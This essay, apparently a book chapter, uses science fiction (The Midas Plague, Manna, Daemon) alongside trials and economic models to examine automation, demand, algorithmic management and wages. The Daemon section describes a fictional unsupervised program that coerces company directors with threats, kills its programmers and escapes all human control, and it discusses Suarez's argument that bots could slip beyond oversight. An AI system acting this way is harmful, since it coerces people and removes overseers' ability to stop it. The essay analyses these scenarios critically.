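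Trials of guaranteed income have tested the value of security. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit but came with fewer conditions. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the control group, though fewer than a third of them answered the survey. In a larger American trial, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. Those given $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week and spent more time on leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these effects had faded by the second.

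So the payments did not make people feel useless, and the Finnish results suggest that Anita is right to value security. But most of the Americans in the trial went on working, and everyone knew the money would stop. No trial has tested lifelong payments to a whole town that has lost nearly all of its jobs.

The people of Ilium finally revolt. Paul becomes the figurehead of the Ghost Shirt Society, a rebel group that Lasher helps to lead, and a mob smashes the machines at the Works and much else in town. The army surrounds the rebels, and their leaders decide to surrender. Before they do, Paul finds a crowd around Bud Calhoun, who is repairing a broken orange-soda machine. Morse sees Bud as a slave of the machine, about to put himself out of work again. But the man who mended Paul's fuel pump is helping Bud, and he looks happier than he did on the hill, now that so much of Ilium needs repair.

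## Who buys the goods when machines do the work?

Readers of these stories often object that a machine economy would have no customers. Once nobody earned wages, goods would go unsold and factories would close, so the economy should collapse before it could exclude anyone for long. Vonnegut avoids this problem with a tax on machines, while Čapek doesn't try to avoid it.

### Walter Reuther at the Ford plant

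The objection is best known as a joke in which Henry Ford II shows Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, around a highly automated factory and asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars.

Rutger Bregman told it this way in the *Washington Post* in 2013, as a legend from the 1960s. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, a post to a mailing list about American English, pointed out that Reuther did claim to have had such a conversation, but in the early 1950s and with an unnamed company official. O'Toole's website, Quote Investigator, lists the retellings. The earliest is in the report of a union conference on automation held in November 1954, which printed the story as a parable set in Ford's Cleveland engine plant. A Connecticut newspaper repeated it that month and warned that it might not be true. By 1956,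 *Time* was calling it one of the most widely told legends about automation.

Reuther repeated the story to an audience of teachers in November 1956, saying the conversation had taken place about three years earlier, and to a Senate subcommittee in January 1958, adding that consumers were still made in the old-fashioned way. Ford himself seems to have been added to the story later. There is good evidence that Reuther told the story, but only his word that the conversation took place.

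His worry was serious in any case. In 1955 he warned a congressional committee about an engine-block line where, Time reported, 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He wanted the government to plan for automation before it caused mass unemployment. People now take the joke to mean that automation defeats itself, which is a stronger claim than his.

The joke is weak as a warning to Ford. If the 76 workers no longer needed on that line each earned $5,000 a year, Ford saves $380,000 a year in wages. If each of them used to buy a $2,000 Ford every four years and never buys another, Ford loses $38,000 a year in sales. It would be foolish to keep paying them just so they could buy its cars. But when every other employer makes the same calculation, Ford also loses the customers whom those firms used to pay.

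### *The Midas Plague*

In Frederik Pohl's *The Midas Plague*, published in the magazine *Galaxy* in April 1954, everyone can have goods that hardly anyone wants. The idea came from the magazine's editor, Horace Gold. The Sinister Science (2021) quotes an account by the writer Barry Malzberg, in which Gold offered the idea to almost all his regular contributors, who told him nobody would believe it. Pohl agreed with them, but eventually found it easier to write the story than to keep refusing, and was astonished when readers loved it.

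Robots, nuclear power and synthetic food have made goods almost limitless. But as Pohl puts it, "a pipeline has two ends", and somebody has to take what comes out. A National Ration Board gives each household a quota of goods to use up, and the poor get the largest quotas. Morey Fry, who is poor, has twenty-six rooms, five cars and nine robots. He works one day a week and spends most of the other days consuming. His wife Cherry comes from a rich family, so she grew up in a five-room cottage, hoeing the garden and playing cards for matchsticks.

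*The Seven Deadly Sins of Science Fiction* (Asimov, Waugh and Greenberg, 1980) filed Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" under gluttony, but Morey consumes out of duty. EBSCO's *Midas World by Frederik Pohl* explains that people who use too few ration stamps are given more as a penalty. When Cherry refuses a diamond pendant on their shopping list, Morey talks her into a ruby bracelet worth the same number of ration points. He also nags her about their unused opera tickets. Eleven psychoanalysts treat him as a group, because he isn't yet rich enough to have only one. The Board inspects the goods he returns as worn out, and sends him a letter saying that some of his August goods are not worn enough. It adds 435 points to his quota, at least 350 of them in textiles and home furnishings.

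One evening Cherry breaks down and says she is tired of being poor. Morey resolves to consume for both of them and starts the next day with two breakfasts and an order for new clothes, but he cannot keep it up. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), he ends up drinking in a dive with people with the same troubles, has an idea, and acts on it before he passes out.

Morey has set his robots to use up his goods. He comes home to find the robot butler wearing his golf shoes and hitting a ball against a wall with his clubs. When the ball is ragged, the robot takes another. Scientists hail Morey as a genius, and the authorities decide to give every member of every family a robot duplicate to consume for them. Morey learns that Cherry is pregnant when an extra robot arrives for the baby.

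Many readers have asked why nobody thought of this before. The critic Damon Knight, whom The Sinister Science also quotes, wondered in 1957 why Morey didn't just flush his surplus food down the drain. He also complained that Pohl kept changing the subject. Ansible's *Midas World*, a review of Pohl's 1983 collection of the story and its sequels, finds the solution implausible even by the story's own rules.

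The factories' huge output is even harder to explain. Interweave Consulting's *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) points out that in a market, a glut on this scale would bring falling prices, bankruptcies and idle plants. In Pohl's world the factories keep running and the state makes people adjust to them. Governments do sometimes pay for goods that nobody will buy. In 1954 the United States was storing large surpluses of wheat and butter to support farmers' incomes. But robots run Pohl's factories, and hardly anyone's income depends on keeping the factories busy. The Ration Board could have solved Morey's problem by turning some of them off.

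### How a robot becomes a customer

The robot butler destroys golf balls only because Morey told it to, so it is not yet a customer. Morey notices that a grinding machine could do the job faster, and wonders what the robots get out of it. He fits them with "satisfaction circuits", which make them want goods by rewarding a robot each time it wears something out. Ryder's *Lessons from science fiction* quotes his reasoning that satisfied robots do more and better work, which makes more goods, which they "can be made to want", and that gives them a reason to work.

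With this change, robots make the golf balls, use them up, and make more because they enjoyed using them. Morey's name is still on the ration book, but neither production nor consumption requires a person to want anything.

The loop is odd because the robots worked perfectly well before they had any wants. Young Rossum would have removed the satisfaction circuits to save money. But if the circuits really do make robots work harder, the golf balls are a kind of fuel, like a human worker's food, rather than simply waste.

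Ryder asks what is left for people once robots both produce and consume. Pohl gives an answer of sorts in the sequels, where robots get the vote and one runs for Congress. Most people move into orbit, and the few who stay want crowds around them, so robots fill the cities and act as residents. A farm robot that loses its job retrains as a mugger and gets a literary critic's vocabulary, because the supply has to be used up. In the last story, the tenants of an all-robot apartment block worry about the neighbourhood after two humans move in.

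### Spending without wages

Satisfaction circuits are unnecessary if the only aim is to keep factories selling. Leaving aside government and foreign trade, everything an economy produces in a year is either consumption or investment. Workers' shopping makes up much of consumption in any modern country, but other spending can replace it.

Suppose a town sells $1,000 of goods a week. Workers earn $600 of this, owners receive the other $400, and both groups spend all of it. Then machines take over all the work. Assume for simplicity that they cost nothing to run, so the owners now receive the whole $1,000. If they spend it, the town still sells $1,000 of goods a week, but with fewer loaves and work boots, and more yachts, private tutoring by software and new machines.

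The owners' consumption isn't essential either. An economy could start with 100 machines, with every 10 machines making one new machine a year and nothing else. It would grow by 10 per cent a year and have about 259 machines after ten years, without any person buying anything from it. All its output would be investment. If the owners used 40 per cent of the machines' capacity to make yachts for themselves, their consumption would slow growth to 6 per cent a year.

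Economists were arguing about this long before there were computers. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from the Russian Empire, claimed in 1905 that capital could go on growing even if machines replaced every worker but one. The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg found it absurd that anyone would keep expanding production forever just to expand it further. Her complaint has some force as a judgement on what an economy is for, but it doesn't explain why the machines would stop. An owner who expects a new machine to earn 10 per cent has a motive to buy it, whether or not anybody consumes what is eventually produced.

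### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case in a paper published in German in 1937 and later in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. His economy has any number of goods and production processes. Each process turns certain amounts of some goods at the start of a year into certain amounts of goods at the end, and doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. A worn machine counts as a different good from a new one, so wear and tear needs no special treatment.

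Workers appear in the model only through the goods they need to stay alive, which count as inputs to production in the same way as coal. Everything above that is reinvested, and nobody buys luxuries. Von Neumann asked how fast such an economy can grow if all its goods increase in step. Write *a* for the amount of a good that a process uses when it runs at its basic scale, *b* for the amount it yields, and *x* for how many times larger than that scale it runs. The answer is the largest number α for which some choice of scales satisfies, for every good,

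total of *b* × *x* ≥ α × total of *a* × *x*,

where each total covers all the processes. If α is 1.1, the economy can grow by 10 per cent a year. Von Neumann proved that such a growth path exists, together with a set of prices at which no process makes a loss if it is in use, and none could earn more than the going rate of interest. That rate is equal to the growth rate.

An example with two industries shows how machines could trade with each other. Builders make machines, and power plants make fuel. Each builder machine needs one unit of fuel a year, and five together produce one new machine. Each plant machine produces 1.1 units of fuel a year. To keep the numbers simple, no machine wears out.

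| | Builders | Power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 50 machines, 50 fuel | 50 machines |
| End of the year | 60 machines | 50 machines, 55 fuel |
| Trade | sell 5 machines, buy 55 fuel | buy 5 machines, sell 55 fuel |
| Start of next year | 55 machines, 55 fuel | 55 machines |

This trade balances at a price of 11 units of fuel per machine. A builder starts the year with a machine and a unit of fuel, together worth 12 units of fuel, and ends it with 1.2 machines worth 13.2, a return of 10 per cent. A power plant also earns 10 per cent, because it turns a machine worth 11 into a machine and fuel together worth 12.1. Both industries have customers and profits, and both grow by 10 per cent a year. The golf balls in Pohl's story would be counted in the same way as the fuel.

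Real economies can't grow like this indefinitely, because ore, land and sunlight don't double when everything else does. Those limits don't come from a lack of buyers. The model also leaves out whoever decides to keep reinvesting, which might be a person, a company board or a piece of software.

Recent work on very capable AI reaches a similar result. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the long run, output grows in proportion to computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Growth does not depend on workers' spending. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how a government could tax the closed loop. They consider a stage at which AI systems absorb so much of the economy's output that a tax on human consumption no longer raises enough money.

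### A slump on the way

Von Neumann proved that a balanced path exists, but not that an economy which had just dismissed its workers would reach it. Reuther's worry is much stronger on this point.

The rule that output equals consumption plus investment does not guarantee that goods will find buyers, because it also holds in a slump. National accountants count unsold goods as investment in inventories. If a town's bakery bakes $300 of bread that nobody buys, the week's accounts still balance. The following week the bakery bakes less and cancels an order for flour, so the miller cuts back too. Consumption and investment still add up to output, but all three have fallen.

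In the town example, sales held up because the owners spent the extra $600 at once. Real shareholders would probably save a good part of it, since rich people spend a smaller share of their income than poor people. Savings can pay for new machines, but someone has to plan and build them, and a bakery's ovens cannot be used to make computer chips. A power station takes years to build, so investment may come too late to replace the spending lost when wages disappear, which can happen in a month. Firms also hesitate to invest when their sales are falling.

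*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas (2026), models the calculation that Ford faced. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the lost demand, because that worker spent most of the wage elsewhere. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, even if all of them can see what is happening. A tax on automation corrects this in the model, but a basic income does not, because it leaves each firm's incentive unchanged. The argument holds only if the owners' new spending falls short of what the workers used to spend on the same firms' products. That seems likely for some years after a wave of layoffs but less likely permanently, because new firms would emerge to sell owners what they want.

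Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities was more sceptical in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a reply to a widely read scenario by Citrini Research in which AI layoffs cause a crash. He argued that a lasting collapse in demand would require several unlikely things at once: businesses adopting AI much faster, AI replacing nearly all labour without running short of computing power, new investment absorbing almost none of the lost spending, and governments doing nothing. Government inaction is the hardest of these to believe, since governments sent money to households within weeks when the pandemic stopped people working in 2020. But these are conditions for a lasting collapse, and a country could have a bad recession without meeting all of them.

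Reuther's question points to a real danger during the years of transition, which governments can reduce, but it does not show that a machine economy is impossible. The need for customers would protect people from exclusion only if owners and governments never found anything else to spend money on.

The restaurants in Brain's *Manna* fare worse. Like Ford, a single restaurant that replaces its staff loses very few customers, but if every employer in town does the same, the restaurant loses its lunch customers. It can't sell to machines instead, as a power plant can, because machines don't eat, and a few rich shareholders won't buy enough hamburgers to make up for the lost sales. The hamburger chain could go bankrupt while the wider economy kept growing. Its owners would therefore have a commercial reason to support payments to the unemployed, which the owners of a chip factory might not share.

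## How does management software take over work in Manna?

In Brain's *Manna*, the hamburger chain Burger-G replaces its managers with software. Some of its thousand restaurants are dirty and slow, and a customer who has one bad visit may avoid all the others, so the company orders software that will run every restaurant in the same way. Manna 1.0 runs on a PC in the back corner of the Cary branch. In one version of the story, its first day is 17 May 2010.

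### Versions 1.0 to 4.0

The PC takes data from the cash registers, so the software can predict when the bins will fill up and the toilets will need cleaning. Customers can also press a button to report a problem. Employees wear headsets, and a synthetic voice gives them one small instruction at a time. For example, it tells Jane to put a warning cone outside the restroom. She does so, says "OK" and hears the next step. The software cannot check the floor itself, so it sends Lisa to do it afterwards.

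The narrator, Jacob, is fifteen and works there. He finds the software's voice creepy for a day or so and then restful, because it never shouts and he hardly has to think. His father tells him he has become a piece of a robot.

Burger-G saves nearly $100 million a year by dismissing more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, about three from each restaurant. It saves another $150 million a year, or about $3,000 per worker with 50 workers in each restaurant, by scheduling the remaining staff better and getting more work out of them. The company therefore gains more from managing the remaining staff than from the dismissals. Other chains have to install Manna too, just as manufacturers in *R.U.R.* had to buy Robots.

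Version 2.0 can make telephone calls. It reminds people about their shifts, finds a replacement when somebody fails to turn up, and calls in extra staff when the restaurant is busy.

Version 3.0 of the software can fire people. When Steven Canis arrives late for the third time, he works normally for half an hour before the voice sends him to the back of the store, where a security guard is waiting with three sheets of paper. The voice reads him the terms of his dismissal and keeps talking all the way to his car, telling him to look down and speak to no one.

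Version 4.0 of Manna can buy services from other companies. When the lines in the car park need repainting, it asks local firms for bids, and their software replies. Manna then checks the firms' references with hundreds of other Manna systems, negotiates, pays a deposit and books the job. The whole process takes less than ten seconds. Manna also times the staff. If a worker takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a cleaning task, it tells them that the industry average is 3 minutes 30 seconds, and anyone who is consistently slow is fired.

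### How shared records lower wages

When a worker applies for a job elsewhere, the new employer's software can request her record, which shows how often she was late, how fast she did each task and how customers rated her. Companies exchange these records freely, so a worker with a bad record can hardly find work anywhere. Manna soon directs about half of American workers, and everyone who wears a headset earns the minimum wage.

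Jacob explains the low pay as a choice between the minimum wage and zero, but he overlooks that employers normally compete for good workers. A restaurant that paid its fastest cook the minimum wage could lose her to a rival, which could use shared records to find her. Brain has a fairly good reason why nobody makes her a better offer, which is that a worker who only follows small instructions is easy to replace with any of the many people out of work.

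The blacklist lowers pay in a different way, which would work even if machines had taken no jobs. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz described the logic in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). An employer who can't watch the staff all day has a reason to pay them more than the lowest wage they would accept, because they then lose more if they are fired.

Suppose a cook values taking it easy at $40 a week, and his manager has a 5 per cent chance of catching and dismissing him in any week he does. He will work hard only if dismissal would cost him at least $800, since 5 per cent of $800 is $40. If he could find a similar job in four weeks, his present job has to pay $200 a week more than the lowest wage he would accept. If a blacklist kept him out of work for forty weeks, an extra $20 a week would be enough.

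| | Chance of dismissal in a slack week | Weeks to find another job | Extra weekly pay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restaurant | 5% | 4 | $200 |
| Headsets only | 50% | 4 | $20 |
| Blacklist only | 5% | 40 | $20 |
| Headsets and blacklist | 50% | 40 | $2 |

The figures are invented, and many people work hard without such a threat. But the example shows why Manna's workers also lose control of their free time. The software may call Jacob and ask whether he can "help", which means arriving within ten minutes. He could refuse one such call, but after a few refusals he would lose this job and probably the next one too.

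Employers have kept blacklists without advanced software. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which held files on more than 3,000 construction workers, many of them active in unions. More than 40 building firms had used it to check applicants.

American fast-food chains had a milder arrangement, in which franchise contracts stopped one restaurant from hiring another's staff. Washington State's attorney general began forcing chains to drop these clauses in 2018. *The Effect of Franchise No-Poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings* (Callaci et al., 2023) found that the pay workers reported then rose by about 4 per cent. The contracts did not involve shared records, but the pay rise is evidence that employers can hold down fast-food wages by limiting where a worker can go next.

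### Robots and Terrafoam

The engineers in Manna already have robots with good legs and fingers, but the robots can't see. A university team gets computer vision to work by linking 1,000 video game consoles, at a cost of $500,000. A few years later, a chip company sells a vision module for $8,000, about nine months' full-time pay at the US minimum wage when the story came out.

Within two years, Burger-G is testing a restaurant staffed by robots on the site where Manna began, and Manna directs them as it used to direct people. The change is easy because the software's headset instructions have already divided the work into steps that need no judgement. In *Player Piano*, the tape of Rudy Hertz's work at his lathe similarly makes it possible to automate machining.

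Jacob has meanwhile become a teacher and then an administrator, which protects him for many years. Manna dismisses him on a Friday afternoon. The network already has data on his bank balance, leases and his relatives, none of whom can take him in. Two robots meet him at the door and put him on a bus to government housing.

The housing is named after Terrafoam, the cheap material used to build it. Each building is a windowless brown cube, 417 feet on each side, designed to hold 76,800 people in five-by-ten-foot rooms. When Jacob arrives, bunk beds are being added to double that number. The government used to send unemployed people money, but letting them choose what to buy was expensive, so it now gives them a bed and three meals a day.

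The residents are no longer customers or workers, whereas even Edgar Hagstrohm in *Player Piano* has thirty dollars to spend. They may go for walks, but robots politely turn them back because of a rabid dog or a flash flood. Anyone who insists gets an injection and wakes up in bed.

A strike would be pointless, and the rich own nearly everything, including the robots that would put down a riot. Elections still take place, but only candidates the rich support can get on the ballot. It is less clear why the rich keep paying for the cubes. Jacob has heard a rumour that somebody is putting contraceptives in the river.

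### The Australia Project

Jacob gets out because his father once bought two shares in a company called 4GC. Its founder, Eric Renson, sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and spent a quarter of the money on 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback. He also bought mines and factories, and built automated plants to make robots. The people of Australia later decided to join. Each person can use only one share, so Jacob gives the other to his roommate, Burt.

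The corporation owns the land and the robots, and the shareholders have equal claims on what the robots make. Each receives 1,000 credits a week without having to work. An outfit costs 6 credits, and most homes cost between 100 and 500 a week. The robots' labour is free, but energy and materials are limited, so credits are used to ration them. Residents can also use credits to influence what the robots produce. Millions of them gave credits in advance towards a hotel in orbit, and the robots built space elevators to reach it.

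The finances are hard to believe. According to Brain, Renson gets everything a billion people need for about $600 billion, or $600 each. The vision module alone costs $8,000, so the budget would buy one module for every thirteen people and leave nothing for the rest of the robot. Robots that build more robots could eventually make up the difference, but the shareholders would need something to live on until then.

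New residents sign a list of nine principles, which include "Nothing is anonymous", "Nothing is owned" and "Obey the rules". They also get an implant called Vertebrane, a computer that replaces three neck vertebrae and connects to the sensory and muscle nerves. Jacob's guide, Linda, presents it as a convenience that lets her call friends and order clothes by thinking, and that exercises her body while she watches a film.

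Vertebrane also records everything its user senses and does. Robots called referees monitor these recordings live for broken rules. If a man runs at somebody with a raised bat, a referee disconnects his brain from his muscles and takes control of his body. Referees also detain people for screaming obscenities in public. Jacob is willing to have the operation because he wants to try the games. Residents order everything through the implant, so living there without one would be difficult.

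Jacob asks what would stop somebody from taking over the system and turning everyone into zombies. Linda answers that Vertebrane learns and makes judgements like a mind, instead of blindly running programs, and that it has a stricter moral code than most people. But people also learn and make judgements, and others still deceive them.

### Technology or ownership?

Linda blames ownership for Terrafoam, and the story mostly supports her. Robots can do all the work in both countries, and the residents of Terrafoam are poor because they have no claim on what the robots make. An equal share of that output for every American would have given Jacob a decent home without any new technology.

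The technology for controlling people is, if anything, more intrusive in Australia. Jacob could take off his headset at the end of a shift at Burger-G, but Vertebrane is an implant. Linda tells him that it is nothing like Manna because its user is always in control, but later in the same conversation she explains that a referee can take over his muscles.

She is more persuasive when she says that everyone helps to make the rules. This second difference between the two countries may matter as much as ownership, because a shareholder with 1,000 credits a week and no say over the referees would be comfortable but entirely at their mercy. Brain describes the shopping in detail but says little about how a billion people agree on rules, or what they could do about a referee that enforced them wrongly.

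Jacob reaches the second society in *Manna* by leaving America rather than by changing it. He and Burt agree that nobody can redesign America, then return to their room and find two women sitting on the bed with a catalogue. Jacob can escape because somebody bought him a share for $1,000, while his neighbours own nothing. A resident of Terrafoam could never afford a share, so the plan helps only people who join before their wages disappear, or whose relatives buy a share for them. The robots let shareholders leave because this means fewer people to feed.

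Australia takes in about 400,000 people a day, according to Brain. At that rate, admitting a billion shareholders would take almost seven years, and everyone else would remain in the cubes.

### From Manna to Patty

Burger King has come closest to building Manna's headset. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) describes a voice called Patty, which 500 of the chain's American restaurants were testing in February. Patty tells employees how to make menu items when they ask. It also alerts the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke, or when a customer scans a code to report a messy bathroom. The code works like Manna's restroom button, except that a human manager decides what to do about the complaint.

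Patty can also track how often staff say "please" and "thank you". The company told Durbin that it uses this for coaching and does not score individuals, but managers can ask how friendly their restaurant is as a whole, according to HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*.

This part of version 1.0 exists, but it helps managers instead of replacing them. Fast-food chains have started by automating one of the crew's jobs, taking orders. At Checkers & Rally's, software takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the crew has to step in half as often as in January. Taking orders mostly requires hearing, so software can do it before robots can see, which is when Brain expected crews to lose their jobs.

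Software that schedules workers the way version 2.0 does is now common in workplaces. Some governments have limited its use, and since 2017 New York City has required fast-food employers to give workers their schedules two weeks ahead and pay extra for late changes.

Software has also dismissed workers in real life, as in version 3.0. In 2019, Colin Lecher of *The Verge* reported that Amazon's warehouse system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, though supervisors could override them. One Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year.

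At some pizza chains, an app called Drivosity scores delivery drivers from 0 to 100. In *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026), Corrin Kearney, a Domino's driver in Texas, says that managers write up anyone who scores below 85 and that low scorers are eventually locked out of the Domino's system. Kearney, who has to write up other drivers, also says the app takes points off for braking hard to avoid a collision. This is one worker's account of one store, and neither company commented. The app's maker also sells a feature that times how fast employees walk between the store and their cars, much as Manna times a friend of Jacob's in the aisles of a supercentre.

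Automated bidding like that in version 4.0 has begun more slowly in real companies. In a trial that Walmart described in 2022, a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64 per cent of them. Reaching agreement took eleven days on average, largely because the suppliers' negotiators were people.

The shared blacklist has not appeared on anything like Manna's scale. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes a weaker version on Taskrabbit and Upwork, where freelancers with poor rankings may stay listed for months while invitations from clients stop coming. But a freelancer's low ranking on one site does not carry over to another.

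The last step, replacing the whole crew, has not happened in ordinary restaurants either. Computer vision has become cheap, but restaurants that use these monitoring systems still employ human crews. Brain was probably too optimistic about robots' dexterity.

### Performance and pay

Worker performance nearly doubles in the first restaurant that the software manages in *Manna*. But Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that a 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid, which combined studies of more than 23,000 real people, found no link between how closely employers monitored them and how well they performed. Monitoring did tend to increase stress. In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, those who felt watched reported less autonomy.

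In one exception, the productivity of top performers on Upwork fell by nearly 20 per cent when they were allowed to switch off their monitoring software but were not told why. It did not fall when they were told that the freedom was a reward for good work.

These studies only partly test Manna, which plans the work and tells people how to do it as well as watching them. Better planning could raise output even if the watching had no effect. Jacob likes not having to think, which is understandable because a clear instruction can be a relief in a chaotic kitchen. But the Canadian results suggest that many people would mind being managed this way more than he does.

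There is much less evidence on pay. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) says that many people who work through apps in the European Union earn less than the minimum wage. That is lower than any wage in Manna, where employers have to pay at least the legal minimum. Many platforms treat their workers as self-employed, and minimum wage laws usually don't cover the self-employed, so the low pay may have more to do with legal status than with algorithms.

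### The law

The EU's Platform Work Directive makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees, and it regulates algorithmic management, meaning software that schedules, instructs, rates or dismisses workers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists workers' rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions. Only a human may decide to dismiss someone or refuse payment, as Montoya (2026) explains in *La UE cambia las normas y, a partir del 2 de diciembre*. Under these rules, a courier in Steven Canis's position could ask for a person to review the case, although that person might simply approve the software's recommendation.

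Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The directive applies to platforms, so it doesn't cover a hamburger restaurant with ordinary employees, though general data protection law gives those employees some rights. American workers have far fewer safeguards.

The directive also lets workers take their ratings with them when they leave a platform. The worker decides who sees these ratings, which is nearly the reverse of how Manna's records work. A courier with excellent ratings can show them to a rival company and perhaps get better work. A courier with poor ratings can keep them private, but if everyone else shows theirs, the rival will probably guess why.

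## How does software run businesses through hired people in Daemon?

In *Manna*, restaurants buy the software that manages their staff, and somebody at head office could in principle switch it off. In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), no head office controls the software. Matthew Sobol, who made a fortune from online games, is dying of brain cancer and leaves behind a program that checks the news for his obituary. When the obituary appears, the program begins to spend his money, recruit followers and take control of companies. Suarez finishes the story in *Freedom™* (2010).

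In programming, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts at set times or when certain events occur. In an interview reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Daemon*, Suarez calls Sobol's version a logic tree, a branching set of rules for responding to different events. The rules are meant to get the program into company networks, gain human followers and manage their work. The program reacts to events without understanding them, and relies on its followers to observe the world for it.

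### From a news report to a payment

The program sets a task, offers a reward or makes a threat, and scans public newsfeeds to check whether anyone has done the task. In a review also carried by the P2P Foundation, Kevin Carson mentions a small machine shop that alters cars and motorcycles to the program's specifications.

Suppose a script is monitoring the news for reports that a company has cancelled a contract. When several sites report it, the script orders six self-driving cars. It sends a drawing of a steering bracket to a machinist it recruited through one of Sobol's games, which select players for skill and certain personality traits. The machinist cuts six brackets. A courier drives them to a garage, where a mechanic fits them and confirms that they work. The program then pays all three people and raises their rank, which gives them more power in its network.

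The machinist has seen only a drawing, the courier only an address, and the mechanic only six cars. None of them has seen the news report that set off the order or knows where the cars will go. Any large manufacturer divides work this way, and a man who makes brackets for Ford may not know which model they are for, but he can ask someone at Ford who does. In Daemon, Sobol was the only person who knew the whole plan, and he is dead. Programmers at his company wrote parts of its code without knowing what they were for, and the program begins by killing two of those programmers.

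One recruit, Anji Anderson, is a reporter who has just lost her job. She investigates stories that help the program, so some of the news it reads comes from its own recruits.

### Why companies obey

All of this takes money, though not superior intelligence. Natalie Philips, who investigates the program for the US National Security Agency, finds that tens of millions of dollars left Sobol's accounts just after he died. She describes something that can buy goods and services but is "answerable to no one and has no fear of punishment". Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World* points out that the program in effect owns itself, because it controls the shell corporations (companies that exist mainly on paper) that hold Sobol's wealth. Reason calls this improbable, but adds that Bitcoin brought it a step closer to reality in 2009.

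The program gets much more money by taking over companies. Once it has infected a firm's network, it plays the directors a video in which Sobol tells them that business will go on as before. It will erase all their data if they contact the authorities, but if they cooperate, they can expect to take customers from the firms that don't. Disgruntled employees help it keep control.

Suppose obeying would cost a company $20 million and losing its data would cost $1 billion. If the directors see a 5 per cent chance that the police will fail to protect them, calling the police costs them $50 million on average, so they will probably obey. A living blackmailer might hesitate to carry out the threat, since a ruined company pays nothing and he could go to prison. Sobol's threat is much easier to believe because he wrote the script before he died and can no longer back down or be arrested.

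The directors no longer manage the company and lose much of their say over its purpose, though the shareholders keep their shares and most of the staff keep their jobs.

Dan Hon argues in a newsletter that such a program would be much harder to write than software for one specific purpose. Seizing so many different systems, he says, would take custom modules and a lot of preparation. Suarez answers that Sobol had a whole company of programmers, and that followers later add tasks and rules of their own. He concedes that a real system would make many kinds of errors. He wrote scenes in which the program failed or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop, but cut them because they slowed the story. Without those scenes, the program looks far more reliable than its design would allow.

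### Suarez's argument about bots

Suarez designed database systems for companies. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he recalls noticing that an algorithm he was working on determined what a thousand people did. He could then easily imagine what somebody could do with bots (programs that act on their own) in the right places.

Suarez (2008) argued in *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality*, an August 2008 talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, that simple bots were already taking over. Bots read number plates, collected tolls and worked out the credit scores that decided whether people got mortgages. The summary by Saffo (2008), *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"*, compares them to parasites, which can be dangerous without being smart. Stray, in *Weak AI Will Win*, took the point to be that people could lose control well before anything on the internet became conscious.

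According to Suarez, automation lets a few people run society while everyone else loses the power to make important decisions. In the worst case, even those few lose control, for example when the only person who knows the password to a company's bot dies. In *Daemon*, Sobol deliberately sets up his software to run without anyone in control after he dies.

The credit score is a weaker example than it looks, because a lender chose to rely on it and could stop. Suarez is more convincing in the Time interview, where he says that efficient systems need fewer people to run them, which "goes counter to democracy". In *R.U.R.*, for example, governments replace their soldiers with Robots and no longer depend on people to fight. But *Daemon* is a poor example of this, since Sobol's program needs thousands of followers and later millions. They could stop it by refusing to work, if they could agree on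 it before the program punished the first few who refused.

His remedy was a new, encrypted internet that would admit only verified humans and a few tame bots to help them. A similar network appears in the second novel.

### Ruled or served?

In *Freedom™*, the followers wear special glasses that overlay the physical world with information from their private network, the darknet. The information includes each member's reputation score and rank on a scale of two hundred levels. In *Book review*, Cutts calls the reputation system a cross between Whuffie, a currency of esteem in a Cory Doctorow novel, and PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages. PageRank gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that many others link to. In a similar reputation system, praise from a respected member counts for more than praise from a newcomer.

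Members live in largely self-sufficient communities called holons and pay each other in darknet credits. In Greeley, Iowa, workshops make tools, electronics and precision parts, and surrounding farms supply food and raw materials. One farmer raises cattle on prairie grass and gets power from two wind turbines. People here are workers, customers and small-scale owners, so they have more to do than people in any other economy in these stories.

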